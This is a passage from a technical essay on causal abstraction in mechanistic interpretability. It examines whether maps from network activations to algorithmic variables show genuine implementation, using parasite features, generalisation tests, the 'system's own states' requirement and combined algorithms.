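Another restriction is that the map must work on inputs not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. This is good evidence that the map had memorised features of the names instead of finding a general variable. The drawback is that a researcher has to decide which new inputs should count. A network may have a real mechanism that works only on ordinary inputs, and a test on very unusual ones would reject it.

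Success on new inputs is not enough either. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, the map used a noun's topic to control Llama's judgement of a sentence. The researchers trained it to link entertainment with positive reviews and food with negative ones, regardless of the adjectives. When they tested it with nouns and adjectives that were not in the training sentences, the intervention still made the target judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. The parasite feature generalised because the distinction between food and entertainment also applies to new nouns.

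A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a similar problem that arises without any learning. Two inputs of a model, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, but only one of them causes the output. The author shows that a high-level model can treat the wrong input as the cause and still satisfy a standard definition of abstraction. The high-level model's predictions fail only if someone sets the inputs to different values, (0, 1) or (1, 0).

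A commenter suggests attaching the condition x₁ = x₂ to the explanation, because some mechanisms work only on typical inputs. The author replies that the condition makes the predictions correct but does not make the explanation good. The condition is still useful, because readers can use it to decide when to stop relying on the model. But they would have to set the two inputs separately to find out which one matters.

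#### States that belong to the system

Kanai and Ma require that the states in a correspondence be "the system's own". Each group of physical states that we treat as one computational state has to make a difference to how the system behaves and how it responds to disturbances. This requirement would exclude the map φ in the XOR example, because a tiny change to the activations could make φ give a completely different value of V even if the change had no effect on the network.

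The requirement's implications for parasite features are less clear. Gender makes a difference to some of a language model's predictions, and so does the direction that controls the verb. The map supplies only the connection between them. The requirement therefore has to apply to the causal links between states as well as to the states. The requirement also depends on which disturbances and measurements we allow, and Kanai and Ma leave that choice to the theory under test.

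#### Separating implementation from explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard define implementation as a bijective translation followed by a constructive abstraction. They accept that, if any translation is allowed, a network implements every algorithm covered by the theorem. They even see a benefit in the theorem, since it guarantees that one could in principle control the network in the terms of any such algorithm.

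One of their examples uses a strange translation. The usual algorithm for the shapes task checks each pair separately (Y₁ and Y₂). The circuit instead computes D₁, which equals Y₁, and D₂, which is the final answer. D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so defining Y₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" recovers the usual algorithm.

To set Y₁ to True in this circuit, we have to set D₁ to True and also give D₂ a new equation, so that it indicates whether the second pair matches. An intervention that only changes a value in the algorithm thus requires rewiring the circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard would still call this implementation, but they doubt that the algorithm explains how the circuit works.

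To count an algorithm as an explanation, they want it to help predict what the system will do in new situations, including after further training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect her to manage arrows too, once she can tell up from down. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task. For example, a variant of a task that asks whether a price is between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

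They also say that reversible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. That is true only for the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, the reversible networks succeeded almost perfectly. The difficulty of finding a map is therefore not a reliable safeguard, and their account depends mainly on generalisation. Their definition of implementation is clear and general, but under it we learn little from the claim that a network implements an algorithm unless we know which maps were allowed.

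### Combining algorithms

A network may also use different algorithms for different inputs. When it adds three numbers, for example, it might start with the first two on some inputs and with the last two on others. Neither algorithm then passes every interchange intervention, but each may pass those that use only the inputs on which the network follows it. In 2025, Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger proposed combining simple algorithms to describe such networks. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, trained on two toy tasks, and found a trade-off between how many inputs the algorithms cover and how accurately they match the network.

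A combined model rules out the claim that one algorithm explains everything, and it can describe a mixed strategy more accurately than any single algorithm could. But each further division of the inputs removes some of the evidence. If we split the inputs into ten equal groups and swap activations only within a group, we test only a tenth of the possible pairs of base and source. If every input has its own group, the base and the source are always the same input, and any algorithm with the right outputs passes. A combined model is therefore more convincing if a simple rule, fixed before the test, determines which algorithm applies to each input. It should also predict what happens when the base and the source come from different groups.
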